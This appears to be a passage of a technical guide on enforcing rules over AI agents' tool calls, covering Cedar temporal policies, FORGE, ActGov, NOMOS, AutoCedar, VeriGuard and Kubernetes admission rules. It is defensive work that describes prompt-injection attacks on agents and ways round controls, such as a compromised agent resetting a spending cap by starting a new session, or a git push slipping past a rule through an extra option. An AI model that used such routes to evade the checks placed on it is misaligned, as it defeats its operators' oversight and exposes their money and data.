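when { context.orderRefundedInLast24Hours }
```

Cedar reads this field the same way it reads `context.input.amount`. If the field is true, the `forbid` matches and the gateway refuses the refund.

### Three transfers under a $5,000 cap

The choice between request and response events becomes more important when an agent sends several calls at once. AWS illustrates this with a cap of $5,000 and three transfers of $2,000 that arrive before any of them has finished. A rule that enforces the cap could look like this:

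```
forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"FundsTarget___transfer_funds",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long).
    (sum x for (x: Long), (t: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 1h
        (AgentCore::Action::"FundsTarget___transfer_funds"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
          input.amount: x
        } && tp(t)))) == spent
    && spent > 5000
};
```

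`sum` adds up the amounts of all transfer requests in the past hour, including the current one, and `exists` gives the total a name. The variable `t` ties each amount to a point in time, so two transfers of $2,000 are counted separately. The rule refuses the call if the total is above 5,000.

Replacing `request` with `response` gives a rule that looks just as sensible but adds up only completed transfers:

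| Transfer | Total of responses | Decision | Total of requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $2,000 | $0 | ALLOW | $2,000 | ALLOW |
| Second $2,000 | $0 | ALLOW | $4,000 | ALLOW |
| Third $2,000 | $0 | ALLOW | $6,000 | DENY |

When the gateway checks the third transfer, no transfer has finished, so the total calculated from responses is still zero and $6,000 leaves the account. Adding the current $2,000 to that total wouldn't help, because each check would count only $2,000, which is well under the cap. A tester who waited for each transfer to finish before sending the next would probably miss the fault.

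Counting requests has a smaller drawback. If the bank rejects an authorized transfer, its amount still counts towards the cap until the hour is up. For a spending limit, overcounting is usually better than undercounting.

Like the faulty cap, the refund rule above matches on responses, so two refunds on order 12345 sent at the same moment would both pass. A safer version would count refund requests for the order and refuse the call if there is more than one. This would also stop an agent from paying twice by retrying after a timeout. But a refund that actually failed would have to wait for the window to pass or for a person to handle it.

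A request for approval authorizes nothing until somebody grants it, so a rule about approvals should match on responses rather than requests and test that the output contains `approved: true`. AWS advises agents to wait for this response before sending the call that depends on it.

### What rules about the past require

A stateful rule is only as reliable as its event history. If a caller can forge an approval event or change its timestamp, the rule will permit actions it shouldn't. InfoQ lists what the operator of a Dogwood system has to provide, including trusted timestamps, authenticated events and strict separation between customers' histories. AWS offers the open-source interpreter for exploring and testing the language, not for production use.

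AgentCore keeps the history for its customers, but only within a session. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the caller supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts with an empty history. A compromised agent that can choose its own identifier can therefore reset the $5,000 cap by starting a new session. AWS warns that such limits are "not a security control against a determined caller". Software outside the agent's control should set the identifier, and the bank or payment system should enforce any limit that has to hold across sessions. The longest window is 24 hours, so a rule that allows only one refund per order, ever, also has to rely on the refund tool's own records.

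Searching the history takes time, and can take longer as the number of events grows. AWS allows 25 temporal rules per policy engine and three temporal operators per rule, which probably helps limit the delay.

The third drawback is that temporal conditions don't support Cedar's automated analysis, which can determine, among other things, whether two sets of rules are equivalent (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024). This is why AWS built a separate language instead of extending Cedar. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) lists the ability to compare rules as one of NVIDIA's reasons for adopting Cedar in its agent sandbox, along with a path to temporal rules.

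A team can keep some of the benefit by using temporal conditions only in `forbid` rules, because adding a `forbid` rule can never allow a call that the other rules refuse. If analysis of the plain Cedar rules proves that they never permit a refund over $500, the proof still holds after the team adds temporal `forbid` rules.

*LEANGUARD* includes a proof, checked in Lean, that its evaluator applies temporal rules correctly to every possible history. The proof rules out a class of bugs in the engine, but a company can still write a rule that differs from the one it intended.

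### FORGE and the origin of data

Dogwood's conditions concern what happened and when, which only roughly indicates what influenced an action. Suppose one agent reads a confidential contract, and another agent in the same session then answers a stranger's question about opening hours. A rule against external messages after any confidential read would block this harmless answer.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that tracks influence directly (it was called PCAS when the paper first circulated). FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph, and draws an arrow from each event to the later events that may depend on it. Before an action runs, FORGE follows the arrows backwards to find everything that could have influenced it.

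The rules are in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to summarize a document from an outside vendor. The document contains a planted instruction, and the agent obeys it by reading an internal file and trying to email the contents to an outsider. These rules stop the email:

```
// an event is tainted if it is untrusted input
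Tainted(x) :- UntrustedInput(x).
// or if it depends on a tainted event
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
```

// secrets spread in the same way
HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).

// refuse an external message that is both
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The second rule refers to itself, so taint passes along a chain of any length, such as from the vendor's document to one agent's summary to another agent's email. The email to the outsider depends on both the vendor's document and the internal file, so FORGE refuses it. An email based only on the vendor's document would pass. Datalog also guarantees that evaluation finishes, which matters because the tool call waits for the check.

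FORGE draws too many arrows rather than too few. It can't determine which sentence in a conversation led a model to act, so it assumes that each new message depends on the whole conversation so far. Within a single conversation, the taint rules therefore depend only on order, and everything after the vendor's document is tainted. Tracking influence helps more when several agents have separate conversations, or when rules check the origin of a single argument, such as the recipient's address. Like any enforcement point, FORGE can't stop actions that bypass it, and its guarantee also depends on an accurate graph.

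### How FORGE performed

In the smallest of several tests by Palumbo and colleagues, a GPT-4.1-mini agent received a document with planted instructions. With only a prompt telling it not to leak data, the agent emailed top-secret files to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent them, and it completed the harmless version of the task every time. In another test, a group of agents searched US drug labels for evidence of side effects. FORGE reduced their unauthorized queries from 40 to zero over 15 trials, and all 15 answers were correct with or without it.

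A working monitor should produce zero violations of its own rules, so the harder test is whether the agent can still complete ordinary tasks. The team tested this with τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations with long written rules about bookings and refunds. Three models attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times each, with and without FORGE, and always had the written rules in their prompts. FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. Nearly all the airline gain came from tasks in which FORGE blocked at least one call, because the agent then received an explanation and could correct itself. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's airline score fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

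Results were less favourable on the AgentDojo benchmark, where agents handle banking, travel and office tasks and some tool results contain planted instructions. The team ran a GPT-4o agent through 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks five times. In all four set-ups below, the software also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results, a simple defence included in the benchmark.

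| Added defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A model selects the allowed tools in advance | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, no consequential action after untrusted input | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, rules on the origin of each argument | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The benchmark counts some attacks as successful even when FORGE blocks the harmful call. Excluding those attacks lowers the last figure to 0.2%. But the agent completed about a quarter fewer harmless tasks with FORGE than with no added defence. Letting a model choose the tools stopped most of the attacks and reduced the number of completed harmless tasks by only about half as much. A bank might still prefer FORGE, but a company whose agent books meeting rooms probably wouldn't. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better in every row.

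FORGE's monitor decided quickly, taking a median of 0.19 milliseconds with 32 agents running at once on the airline tasks. In other tests, most of the delay came from agents trying again after a refusal.

### Rules that use a model's output

One of FORGE's airline rules refuses a booking that includes bags unless the fact `UserRequestedBags` is true. Software has to infer that fact from what the customer wrote. If it misreads the conversation, FORGE can apply the rule correctly and still make the wrong decision.

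AgentCore has a similar feature. A Cedar rule can call an AWS guardrail, a service that scans text for things such as personal data, and use the result as a condition:

```
when {
  BedrockGuardrails::SensitiveInformation(
    ["ACCOUNT_NUMBER"],
    [context.input.body]
  ).count() == 0
}
```

The rule is deterministic, so the same count always leads to the same decision. The count is less dependable, because a detector might miss an account number spelled out in words or mistake an order number for an account number. When a detector returns a score instead of a count, somebody also has to choose a threshold by testing on real calls.

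*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around this division of labour. For each proposed tool call, the system fills in a record with a fixed set of fields. Ordinary software fills in some of them, such as whether an earlier step still needs the user's approval. A language model fills in the fields that require understanding text, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted source, and it must choose each value from a short list. Fixed rules, not the model, then use the completed record to decide whether to allow the call.

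Because the record has a limited number of possible values, software can check the rules against all of them before anyone uses the system. ActGov uses the Z3 solver to search for a combination of values for which the rules would violate a stated safety requirement. If Z3 proves that no such combination exists, the requirement holds for every record. The proof doesn't cover whether a record is correct. If a web page supplies an attacker's email address and the model labels it as coming from the user, the verified rules may approve the message.

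AgentDyn is a benchmark whose tasks often require agents to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. In tests on it, attacks succeeded against four undefended models 3.6% to 11.1% of the time, and ActGov cut that to 0.7% or less. With Qwen3.6-flash, the share of harmless tasks completed stayed at 66.7%, but with DeepSeek-v4-pro it fell from 76.7% to 60.0%. The attacks came from existing benchmarks and targeted the agent. An attacker who knew about ActGov would try to mislead the model that fills in the record, and these tests don't measure how often that would work.

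ActGov also performed poorly on unfamiliar tasks. A language model drafted its rules from example tasks and attacks, and people reviewed them. When the team applied rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10.0% of the harmless tasks. No attack succeeded, but the rules blocked almost everything.

A model's output is safest when it can only make a decision stricter. Suppose a fixed rule limits refunds to $500, and a fraud score can block refunds below that limit but can't raise the limit. A wrong score may then block an honest customer's refund or fail to block a fraudulent one, but it can't allow a refund above $500.

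### Can intent be written as a rule?

People who build these systems disagree about how much the decision should depend on a model. The case for fixed rules is strongest where the possible loss is easy to describe. Brooker (2026), an AWS engineer who helped to introduce Dogwood, gives the example of an agent that can refund each order only once, and for no more than the purchase price. The company can calculate the most it could lose, however an attacker tricks the model. AWS argues more generally that controls for agents can scale only if the rules are easier for people to reason about than the agent's behaviour. A second model reading the same conversation doesn't meet that standard, and the text that fooled the agent may fool it too.

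AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, calculates that an agent that makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps has only about a 35% chance (more precisely, 37%) of completing 1,000 steps without one, according to *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026). The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never recovers from one, so it is too pessimistic for many tasks. But a model that reviews each step also makes mistakes, and those accumulate in the same way. Garman was introducing Greenlight, a service that checks every tool call against rules a team has approved, according to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026).

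The opposing argument is that fixed rules often can't distinguish what the user wants from what an attacker wants. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in her inbox. The account number has to come from an email, which is also where an attacker would put a false one. A rule against paying accounts named in emails would block the task, but allowing such payments would also permit the attack. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that plans and rules fixed in advance fail when the right next step depends on what the agent finds. In their AgentDyn tests, CaMeL and ACE, two systems that rely on strict data separation or advance plans, completed none of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran these rival systems themselves and had to adapt CaMeL, so its designers might have got better results. Still, FORGE's 33.2% on AgentDojo also shows how much a strict rule can limit what an agent can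 do.

One response is to have a model write new rules for each task, as Conseca does. The software can then enforce those rules exactly. Palumbo and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the rules match what the user wanted, so FORGE requires people to finalize the rules before the agent starts. They accept that FORGE therefore can't adapt by itself to unforeseen tasks. *Sapien* (2026) takes a middle position. Its rules specify the permitted order of tool calls and the values that must carry over from one call to the next. The rules can also include narrow questions in ordinary language for a model to answer.

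A company with the right records can settle some questions of intent with ordinary rules. In the invoice example, the payment tool could check the account number against a list of approved suppliers. No model would have to assess the email, but someone would have to keep the list up to date and decide how to handle new suppliers.

Other questions can't be answered from records alone. If a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, no field in the order shows whether that is true. A model can assess the claim, and fixed rules can limit the loss if it is wrong. With 200 open orders and a limit of one refund per order, each under $500, a model that approved every claim would pay out less than $100,000. The company can decide in advance whether it could bear that loss, as long as the payment system enforces the one-refund limit across all sessions.

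## Writing rules from prose and testing them before use

Suppose a company's written policy says that an agent may refund up to $500 without approval. The Cedar rule from earlier examples permits refunds under $500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. The rule is valid Cedar and the engine applies it correctly, but it doesn't match the company's written policy.

Proofs about an engine, such as those for Cedar and LEANGUARD, show that it applies rules as written. Tests and automated analysis can show that a rule does something its author didn't expect. Neither can determine what the company wanted, which is often the hardest part of writing rules for agents, because many of those rules start as prose written for people.

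### Unit tests for the privileged-container rule

A unit test gives the engine an invented request and compares the decision with the one the author expects. It needs no cluster and usually takes milliseconds, so a team can run hundreds of tests whenever somebody edits a rule. Open Policy Agent's command for this is `opa test`, and Kyverno and Gatekeeper have their own.

The table below lists five tests for the rule against privileged containers, with the results for two careless versions of it. One version covers only the ordinary containers. The other covers all three lists of containers but leaves out the `has` checks on their security settings. Wrong decisions are in bold.

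| Test | Right decision | Checks ordinary containers only | Lacks the `has` tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container, no security settings | Admit | Admit | **Reject** |
| Ordinary container, `privileged: false` | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| Ordinary container, `privileged: true` | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Privileged init container beside a harmless ordinary one | Reject | **Admit** | Reject |
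| Privileged ephemeral container added to a running Pod | Reject | **Admit** | Reject |

The first careless version misses the init and ephemeral containers. Its author might never notice, because it passes all three tests on ordinary containers, the tests most people would think to write. The second version blocks valid work. It rejects any Pod with a container that has no security settings, so it would keep most new Pods out of the cluster.

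A team needs tests that expect approval as well as tests that expect refusal. An admission rule that applies to the wrong type of object never rejects a Pod, so it passes every test that expects a Pod to be admitted. Cedar denies by default, so if the only `permit` for refunds names a role that nobody holds, Cedar refuses every refund and every test that expects a refusal passes. Tests should also check that a refusal happened for the expected reason, since an unrelated error can produce the same result.

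### Coverage, staging clusters and replay

Coverage is the share of a rule's lines that ran during the tests. Open Policy Agent reports it if the user adds `--coverage` to the test command. Low coverage is a useful warning, but high coverage doesn't show that the rule handles every case. A rule that checks only ordinary containers can reach full coverage without any test on init containers, because coverage doesn't count lines the author forgot to write.

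Unit tests usually pass the Pod directly to the rule's expressions, so they can't reveal that the binding is missing, that `resources` omits `pods/ephemeralcontainers`, or that a mutating webhook adds a privileged helper to every Pod. A staging cluster, which is a copy of the production cluster without real users, can reveal these problems. The ephemeral container especially needs this test because Kubernetes only allows it to be added to a Pod that already exists.

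Replay means running a new rule over requests recorded in production and listing the decisions that would change. The recordings include requests that a test writer might not think of, such as those from a monitoring program that has needed a privileged container for years. But they contain only past requests, so they won't include a new kind of attack. Tests that compare decisions also don't measure processor use, which is how a Cloudflare firewall rule passed its tests in 2019 and then exhausted the company's processors.

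### Checks before admission

Teams can run many admission rules on a developer's file before it reaches the cluster. CNCF compares four places to run them. A check in the editor responds fastest, but colleagues can't see the result. A check on the pull request, the page where colleagues review a change, shows the problem to everyone discussing the change, though people often skip this step. Continuous integration, the automated tests that run on each change, leaves a central record, but by the time it fails the developer may have moved on to other work. Admission control enforces the rules most strongly but gives feedback last.

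The early checks save time but can't replace admission control. Browser tools that check pull requests run on the reviewer's own computer, so people can bypass them. These tools also can't look up what the cluster already contains.

This practice carries over to agents only in part. The rule can go through review and continuous integration, and so can any code or configuration that an agent writes, but the agent's direct actions can't. Bob's Pod file may exist for days before he submits it, whereas an agent's refund request exists only for a moment between the model's output and the payment, so a colleague has no draft to review.

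### How Cedar rules become formulas

A unit test covers one request, but software can check some properties of Cedar rules for every possible request. The software translates the rules into a logical formula and gives it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true.

Take the two refund rules from earlier, one permitting refunds under $500 and the other forbidding any refund on order 12345. Leaving out the user, the tool and the gateway, they permit a refund of amount *a* on order *o* when:

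```
a < 500  and  o ≠ "12345"
```

Suppose somebody changes `<` to `<=` to match the written policy. To find out whether the change permits anything new, the software asks for a request that the new rules permit and the old ones refuse:

```
(a ≤ 500 and o ≠ "12345")  and not  (a < 500 and o ≠ "12345")
```

The solver might return a request for a $500 refund on order 67890. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) calls this a counterexample, a concrete request that shows where two sets of rules differ. If no values made the formula true, the solver would have proved that the change permits nothing new for any amount or order number, which unit tests could not prove, however many were run.

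The same method can find a rule that never permits anything, such as AWS's example of a refund rule that requires the customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum because somebody wrote "and" instead of "or". It can also find a rule that permits everything, or a `forbid` that cancels a `permit` completely.

In another AWS example, a rule permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products, and an edit narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The new rule permits a discount on 73 limited-edition items, which the old one refused, so the analysis labels the change "more permissive". A reviewer could easily misread the edit as stricter because it adds a condition, but one who sees the label knows to ask whether the company wanted the change.

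The analysis only covers questions that its users or designers thought to ask. The condition `amount < 500` also permits a refund of −$400, which a badly written payment tool might treat as a charge. This is valid in Cedar, so somebody has to ask whether the rules ever permit a negative amount. Another AWS rule forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order, but it takes the order date from the call's arguments, so a misled agent could supply a more recent date and satisfy the rule.

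### From an English sentence to a rule in AgentCore

AgentCore can draft Cedar rules from an administrator's description in English. It first generates a Cedar schema from the definitions of the tools on the gateway. A language model then writes the rules, and Cedar checks that they refer to real tools and arguments. An analysis then looks for rules that permit everything, refuse everything or contain impossible conditions. Errors go back to the model for correction.

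According to AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*, users should review the generated drafts and create policies from them within seven days, after which AgentCore deletes the drafts. When users attach policies to a gateway, AgentCore analyses the whole set again, and the attachment fails if it finds an error such as a conflict between rules. The feature can also draft temporal rules, which people need to test more thoroughly because Cedar's tools can't analyse them.

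AWS writes that the feedback loop makes the drafts significantly more accurate, but its post gives no error rates. The checks are also quite general. If the administrator asks for refunds up to $500 and the model writes `amount <= 5000`, the rule would probably pass because it refers to a real tool, permits some refunds and refuses others. The person reviewing the draft would then have to catch the wrong limit.

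### Checking a rule against its requirement

AutoCedar is meant to catch errors like that by putting the requirement in a checkable form before any rules are written. A model breaks the policy into small statements, and a reviewer approves them one at a time. The software uses the approved statements to calculate the smallest set of requests the rules must permit and the largest set they may permit. A model then writes the rules, and the solver checks them against both limits.

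The review matters because later checks can miss errors in the schema. In one example, a musician's bandmates are allowed to download the tracks on a new album. If the schema records only that a user has the role "band member", members of every other band can download them too. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check can detect this, because every later check uses the same schema.

The test of AutoCedar used 200 requirements, each with a Cedar policy known to be correct. AutoCedar's rules permitted exactly the right requests in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the rules directly. Three runs didn't finish. In the remaining 19 cases, the rules passed every check but were wrong. In 17 of those, AutoCedar's own target required the rules to permit something that the correct policy refuses.

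So about one in ten finished policies was wrong despite a proof that it met its target. That is much better than direct generation, but the requirements in this test were clearer than most company documents. Also, Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested the version in which a person, rather than a model, approves the statements.

### Static checks and replay in NOMOS

Some draft rules can't work under any reading of the policy. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often a language model produces them. NOMOS takes a written policy, the list of tools and a fixed vocabulary of conditions, such as whether the user has confirmed a change. A person prepares the vocabulary for each area of business. A model reads the policy five times and proposes rules using only those conditions. Ordinary software then checks the proposals and keeps those that a majority of the five readings support.

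A retail policy in the test required the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool before authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past the first step. For an airline policy, the model proposed a rule that would have required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight's status. Other proposed rules referred to arguments that their tools didn't have.

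Because of structural defects like these, NOMOS repaired or rejected 29 of 79 airline proposals and 7 of 53 retail proposals. After it merged duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate run with all the checks turned off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. The checks take little compute and need no solver, but they examine one rule at a time, so they can miss two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other.

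A rule can also run and still enforce the opposite of the policy. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model's rule passed the static checks but forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time agents should send them.

Yu and colleagues found the problem by replaying the rule over recorded conversations in which an agent without any rules had completed its task. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests. The same condition also applied to a tool that resumes a phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 tool calls. NOMOS therefore flagged only the condition's use with payment requests, and a person could correct that without discarding the rest.

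Replay results need careful interpretation because an agent can break a rule and still complete its task. In the airline recordings, the confirmation rule would have refused 5 of the 6 bookings made in successful runs. Most refusals of this kind came from agents that made a second change after a single "yes". A live agent can ask the customer again after a refusal, but a recording continues unchanged. NOMOS flags a rule only when it would refuse at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful runs, so a rule that wrongly blocks half of them would pass.

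### Violations missed and valid work blocked

Yu and colleagues wrote a separate set of rules by hand to count the violations that NOMOS missed. With NOMOS, the share of the airline agent's changes to data that broke those rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6% (3 of 116). In retail, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9% (40 of 582). Of those 40 violations, 21 broke two clauses for which NOMOS had no rule. The model had proposed rules from only 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy, and the finished rules don't show what it skipped.

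Those percentages depend on how one reads the policy. The airline requires explicit confirmation before any change, but a customer might say "yes" once to several announced changes. The agent without NOMOS broke the rules in 66.3% of its changes if each change needs its own "yes", and in 36.8% if one "yes" covers all the announced changes. Testing can't determine which reading is right, so someone at the airline has to decide.

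The airline agent completed 47.6% of its tasks with NOMOS and 39.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement was clearer when a task counted only if the agent completed it two, three or four times. In retail, the rate fell slightly, from 52.4% to 50.2%. The costs were much higher in some parts of AgentDojo, the benchmark with instructions planted in tool results. It has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a page for each group of tasks:

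| Tasks | Successful attacks, without → with NOMOS | Harmless tasks completed, without → with NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Workplace chat | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

Most of the rules check whether the user named the recipient, link or file that the agent wants to act on. Users of a chat service often ask an agent to find something and pass it on, such as an article a colleague posted. The user hasn't named that article's link, so the rule can't distinguish it from an attacker's. A team that looked only at the attack column would deploy an assistant that fails six out of seven harmless tasks.

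*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* describes a system that translated an 88-rule policy for medical-record agents into Cedar, and reports how many recorded runs the Cedar rules would have blocked. On ordinary tasks, 259 runs tried to change a record, and the rules would have blocked 253 of them. The paper treats a higher share as better coverage, but a single rule that refused every change would score 100%. It doesn't report how many of the blocked changes were valid, which a hospital would need to know before using the rules.

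### Proofs and their limits in VeriGuard

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) aim for a stronger guarantee with *VeriGuard*, which takes in a security request in ordinary language and a description of the agent. A model writes a Python function that allows or refuses actions, along with constraints, which are formal statements of what must be true before and after the function runs. VeriGuard then lists ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible reading itself.

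Next, it generates tests and revises the function until they pass. Finally, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the function meets the constraints. A constraint might require the function to refuse every refund over $500. Nagini could prove that the function refuses all such refunds, but not that $500 is the right limit. A model wrote the constraint too, so Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to check it.

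VeriGuard made every decision correctly on a benchmark of access to hospital databases. On a second benchmark, where certain users are barred from certain web tasks, the version with GPT-4o caught 99.0% of the forbidden actions, but 8.7% of its refusals were wrong. Both benchmarks state their access rules fairly clearly, so the results are weak evidence of how VeriGuard would handle a vague company policy. As in ActGov, a model also fills in the inputs at run time, so a function proven correct can still allow the wrong refund if those inputs are wrong.

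In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash on an attack benchmark, VeriGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 51.9% to zero. A simpler defence, in which a model judged each action directly, also reached zero, but its agents completed only 40.2% of their tasks, compared with 63.3% for VeriGuard. Much of this gain probably came from explaining refusals to the agent, because VeriGuard's figure was only 44.6% when it stopped tools without an explanation. Attack success had already reached zero before the formal verification stage, so these tests don't show how much security the proofs added.

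### Tests that repeat the mistake

If a model reads "up to $500" as "under $500", it may write `amount < 500` and then a test that expects a refusal at exactly $500. The test passes, and a reviewer who sees only the result becomes more confident in a wrong rule. VeriGuard is vulnerable to this problem because models produce its function, tests and constraints from the same request.

Hand-written rules can contain the same mistake as generated ones. The airline policy in the NOMOS tests says that passengers can't modify basic economy flights, but another clause lets them change cabin if they keep the same flights. NOMOS produced a rule that refused both kinds of change, and the hand-written reference rules contained the same error. The two sets therefore agreed on all 228 recorded calls that the NOMOS airline rules refused, but this agreement didn't show that every refusal was right.

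Yu and colleagues found the error by giving another model the full policy and conversation and asking it to judge a sample of the refusals. That model correctly objected to three of the refused cabin changes, but it approved a fourth refusal because it also misread the clause. It was not a reliable judge in general, since 30 of its 77 disagreements with the hand-written rules in a separate audit were its own mistakes about recorded facts.

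It is safer for the people responsible for a policy to write down the expected decisions before anyone drafts the rule. For refunds, they could list a few amounts, including exactly $500, and the decision for each. For the airline, they should include cases where two clauses apply, such as a cabin upgrade on a basic economy ticket. They don't need to know Cedar to do this. If they disagree about a decision, the policy was ambiguous, and it is better to find that out before an agent uses the rule.

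### Amounts, free text and sequences

Infrastructure teams' methods carry over best to typed fields. For a limit of $500 in whole dollars, tests at −1, 0, 499, 500 and 501 cover the likely mistakes, and Cedar's analysis can check every other amount. The tests should also include a recorded call to confirm that the tool counts in dollars, not cents. The results hold until somebody changes the tool's schema.

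Free text is much harder. AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals*, documentation for a toolkit for building agents, includes a rule that stops a coding agent from publishing code with `git push`. The rule refuses a git command whose first argument is `push`, and the unit test supplied with it passes. But git also accepts options before the command, so this additional test would fail:

```rego
test_push_from_another_folder if {
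  decision.decision == "deny" with input as {
    "tool": {"name": "git"},
    "args": {"args": ["-C", "project", "push"]}
  }
}
```

The first argument is now `-C`, so no rule matches, and the toolkit allows unmatched calls unless the author adds a default refusal. Adding a rule for `-C` wouldn't cover git's other options or a script that runs git without naming it in the command. AI SDK recommends refusing any shell command that software can't reduce to a clean, recognizable form. That is better than listing every dangerous command, although it will also block some harmless ones.

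An agent with ten tools can make a million different sequences of six calls, before counting different arguments. Testers can't try them all, so they have to choose sequences that are likely to expose a fault. For a rule that permits transfers only to an account the agent has looked up, AWS's documentation gives the expected decision for a transfer with no lookup, a transfer after looking up the same account, and a transfer after looking up a different one. A team should also test an expired lookup and a new session. For rules that count or add up earlier calls, it should send several calls at once to catch faults like the one in the $5,000 cap.

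The closest equivalent to a staging cluster is a copy of the agent's tools with invented customers and a payment service that moves no money. A team can run the real agent there, with and without planted instructions, and count the violations that get through and the valid tasks that fail. The agent will take some sequences of actions that nobody listed. The team should repeat the runs when it changes the model, because the old recordings show only how the previous model behaved.

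## Versioning and distributing rules

A rule that passed every test can later give a different decision even if nobody has edited it, because the decision also depends on the data the rule looks up, the engine, the rule language and the schema of the request. Each of these can change separately from the others and from the rule's text, and different people are often responsible for them.

### Five parts of a decision

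Here is the refund limit again, this time in Rego, with the amount kept in a separate data file:

```rego
package refunds

default allow := false

allow {
  input.amount < data.limits.refund
}
```

`input` is the request, and `data.limits.refund` is the company's refund limit, currently 500. The rule permits a $400 refund. In the table below, the rule's text stays the same while the other four parts change one at a time.

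| Part | Change | Result for a $400 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The finance team lowers the limit to 300 | Refused |
| Engine | After an upgrade, the engine accepts connections only from its own machine, but the gateway runs on another | No decision |
| Language | A new version of Rego requires the word `if` after `allow` | No decision, because the rule doesn't compile |
| Request schema | The refund tool switches to cents, so the amount is 40000 | Refused |

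The engine and language changes are real, and both came with Open Policy Agent 1.0.

After the switch to cents, the gateway would refuse every refund of $5 or more, and customers would soon complain. A switch from cents to dollars is more dangerous, because a limit of 50000 written for cents would then permit a refund of $49,999, and no customer would complain.

A schema check would miss both switches. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, AgentCore converts a tool's integer arguments to Cedar's `Long` type and its `number` arguments to `Decimal`. Dollars and cents can both be integers, so the schema stays the same. One safeguard is to put the unit in the field's name, such as `amountCents`. A developer who changes the unit then has to rename the field, and the old rule refers to a field that no longer exists.

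That protects a `permit` but not a `forbid`, because Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error, for example by reading a missing field. If the tool's developer renames `orderId` to `order_id`, the fraud team's block on order 12345 stops working, while the rule permitting refunds under $500 still works, so someone needs to recheck every `forbid` when a tool changes.

### Sidecar containers in Kubernetes 1.29

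Kubernetes operators have the same problem when a new release changes the Pod schema, as version 1.29 did to add sidecar containers. A sidecar is a helper, such as a log collector, that runs alongside the main program. Kubernetes put sidecars in the existing list of init containers and marked them with a new field, `restartPolicy: Always`. Before that, every init container had to finish before the main program started.

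A webhook that was written before the change and caps a Pod's memory might rely on init containers stopping before the main program runs. For a program and a sidecar that need 600 MB each, it would count 600 MB instead of 1,200 MB. A mutating webhook built with an older library might also drop the unfamiliar field when it edits the Pod. The sidecar would then become an ordinary init container that never finishes, so the main program would never start. The rule against privileged containers still works because it already checks the init list.

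The Kubernetes documentation says that API changes rarely break objects, but that even stable APIs are likely to change. It advises webhook authors to plan for new fields, and operators to test their webhooks in a staging cluster before each minor upgrade, such as from 1.28 to 1.29. A validating check can confirm that sidecars still have `restartPolicy: Always` after all mutating webhooks have run.

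### Security levels pinned to a version

Kubernetes has also removed a type of rule. PodSecurityPolicy was a built-in admission controller that enforced rules administrators wrote about Pods. It was hard to use safely because the rule that applied to a Pod depended on the permissions of whoever created it, and there was no log-only mode for testing rules. Sable (2021) announced in *PodSecurityPolicy Deprecation* that it would keep working for several more releases while the project built a replacement. Kubernetes (2022) reported that version 1.25, released sixteen months later, removed it and made the replacement, Pod Security admission, stable. Any rules that a team had not migrated by then stopped taking effect.

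The replacement has three fixed security levels: privileged, baseline and restricted. An administrator chooses one by labelling a namespace. As Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* explains, a second label can pin the level to the definition that shipped with a particular Kubernetes version:

```yaml
pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce: baseline
pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce-version: v1.33
pod-security.kubernetes.io/warn: baseline
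pod-security.kubernetes.io/warn-version: latest
```

These labels matter because version 1.34 made the baseline level stricter by banning the `host` field in probes, which are requests that check whether a container is healthy. A Pod's author could use that field to send the requests to another machine. *KEP-4940*, the Kubernetes proposal behind the change, recognized that some users might depend on the field.

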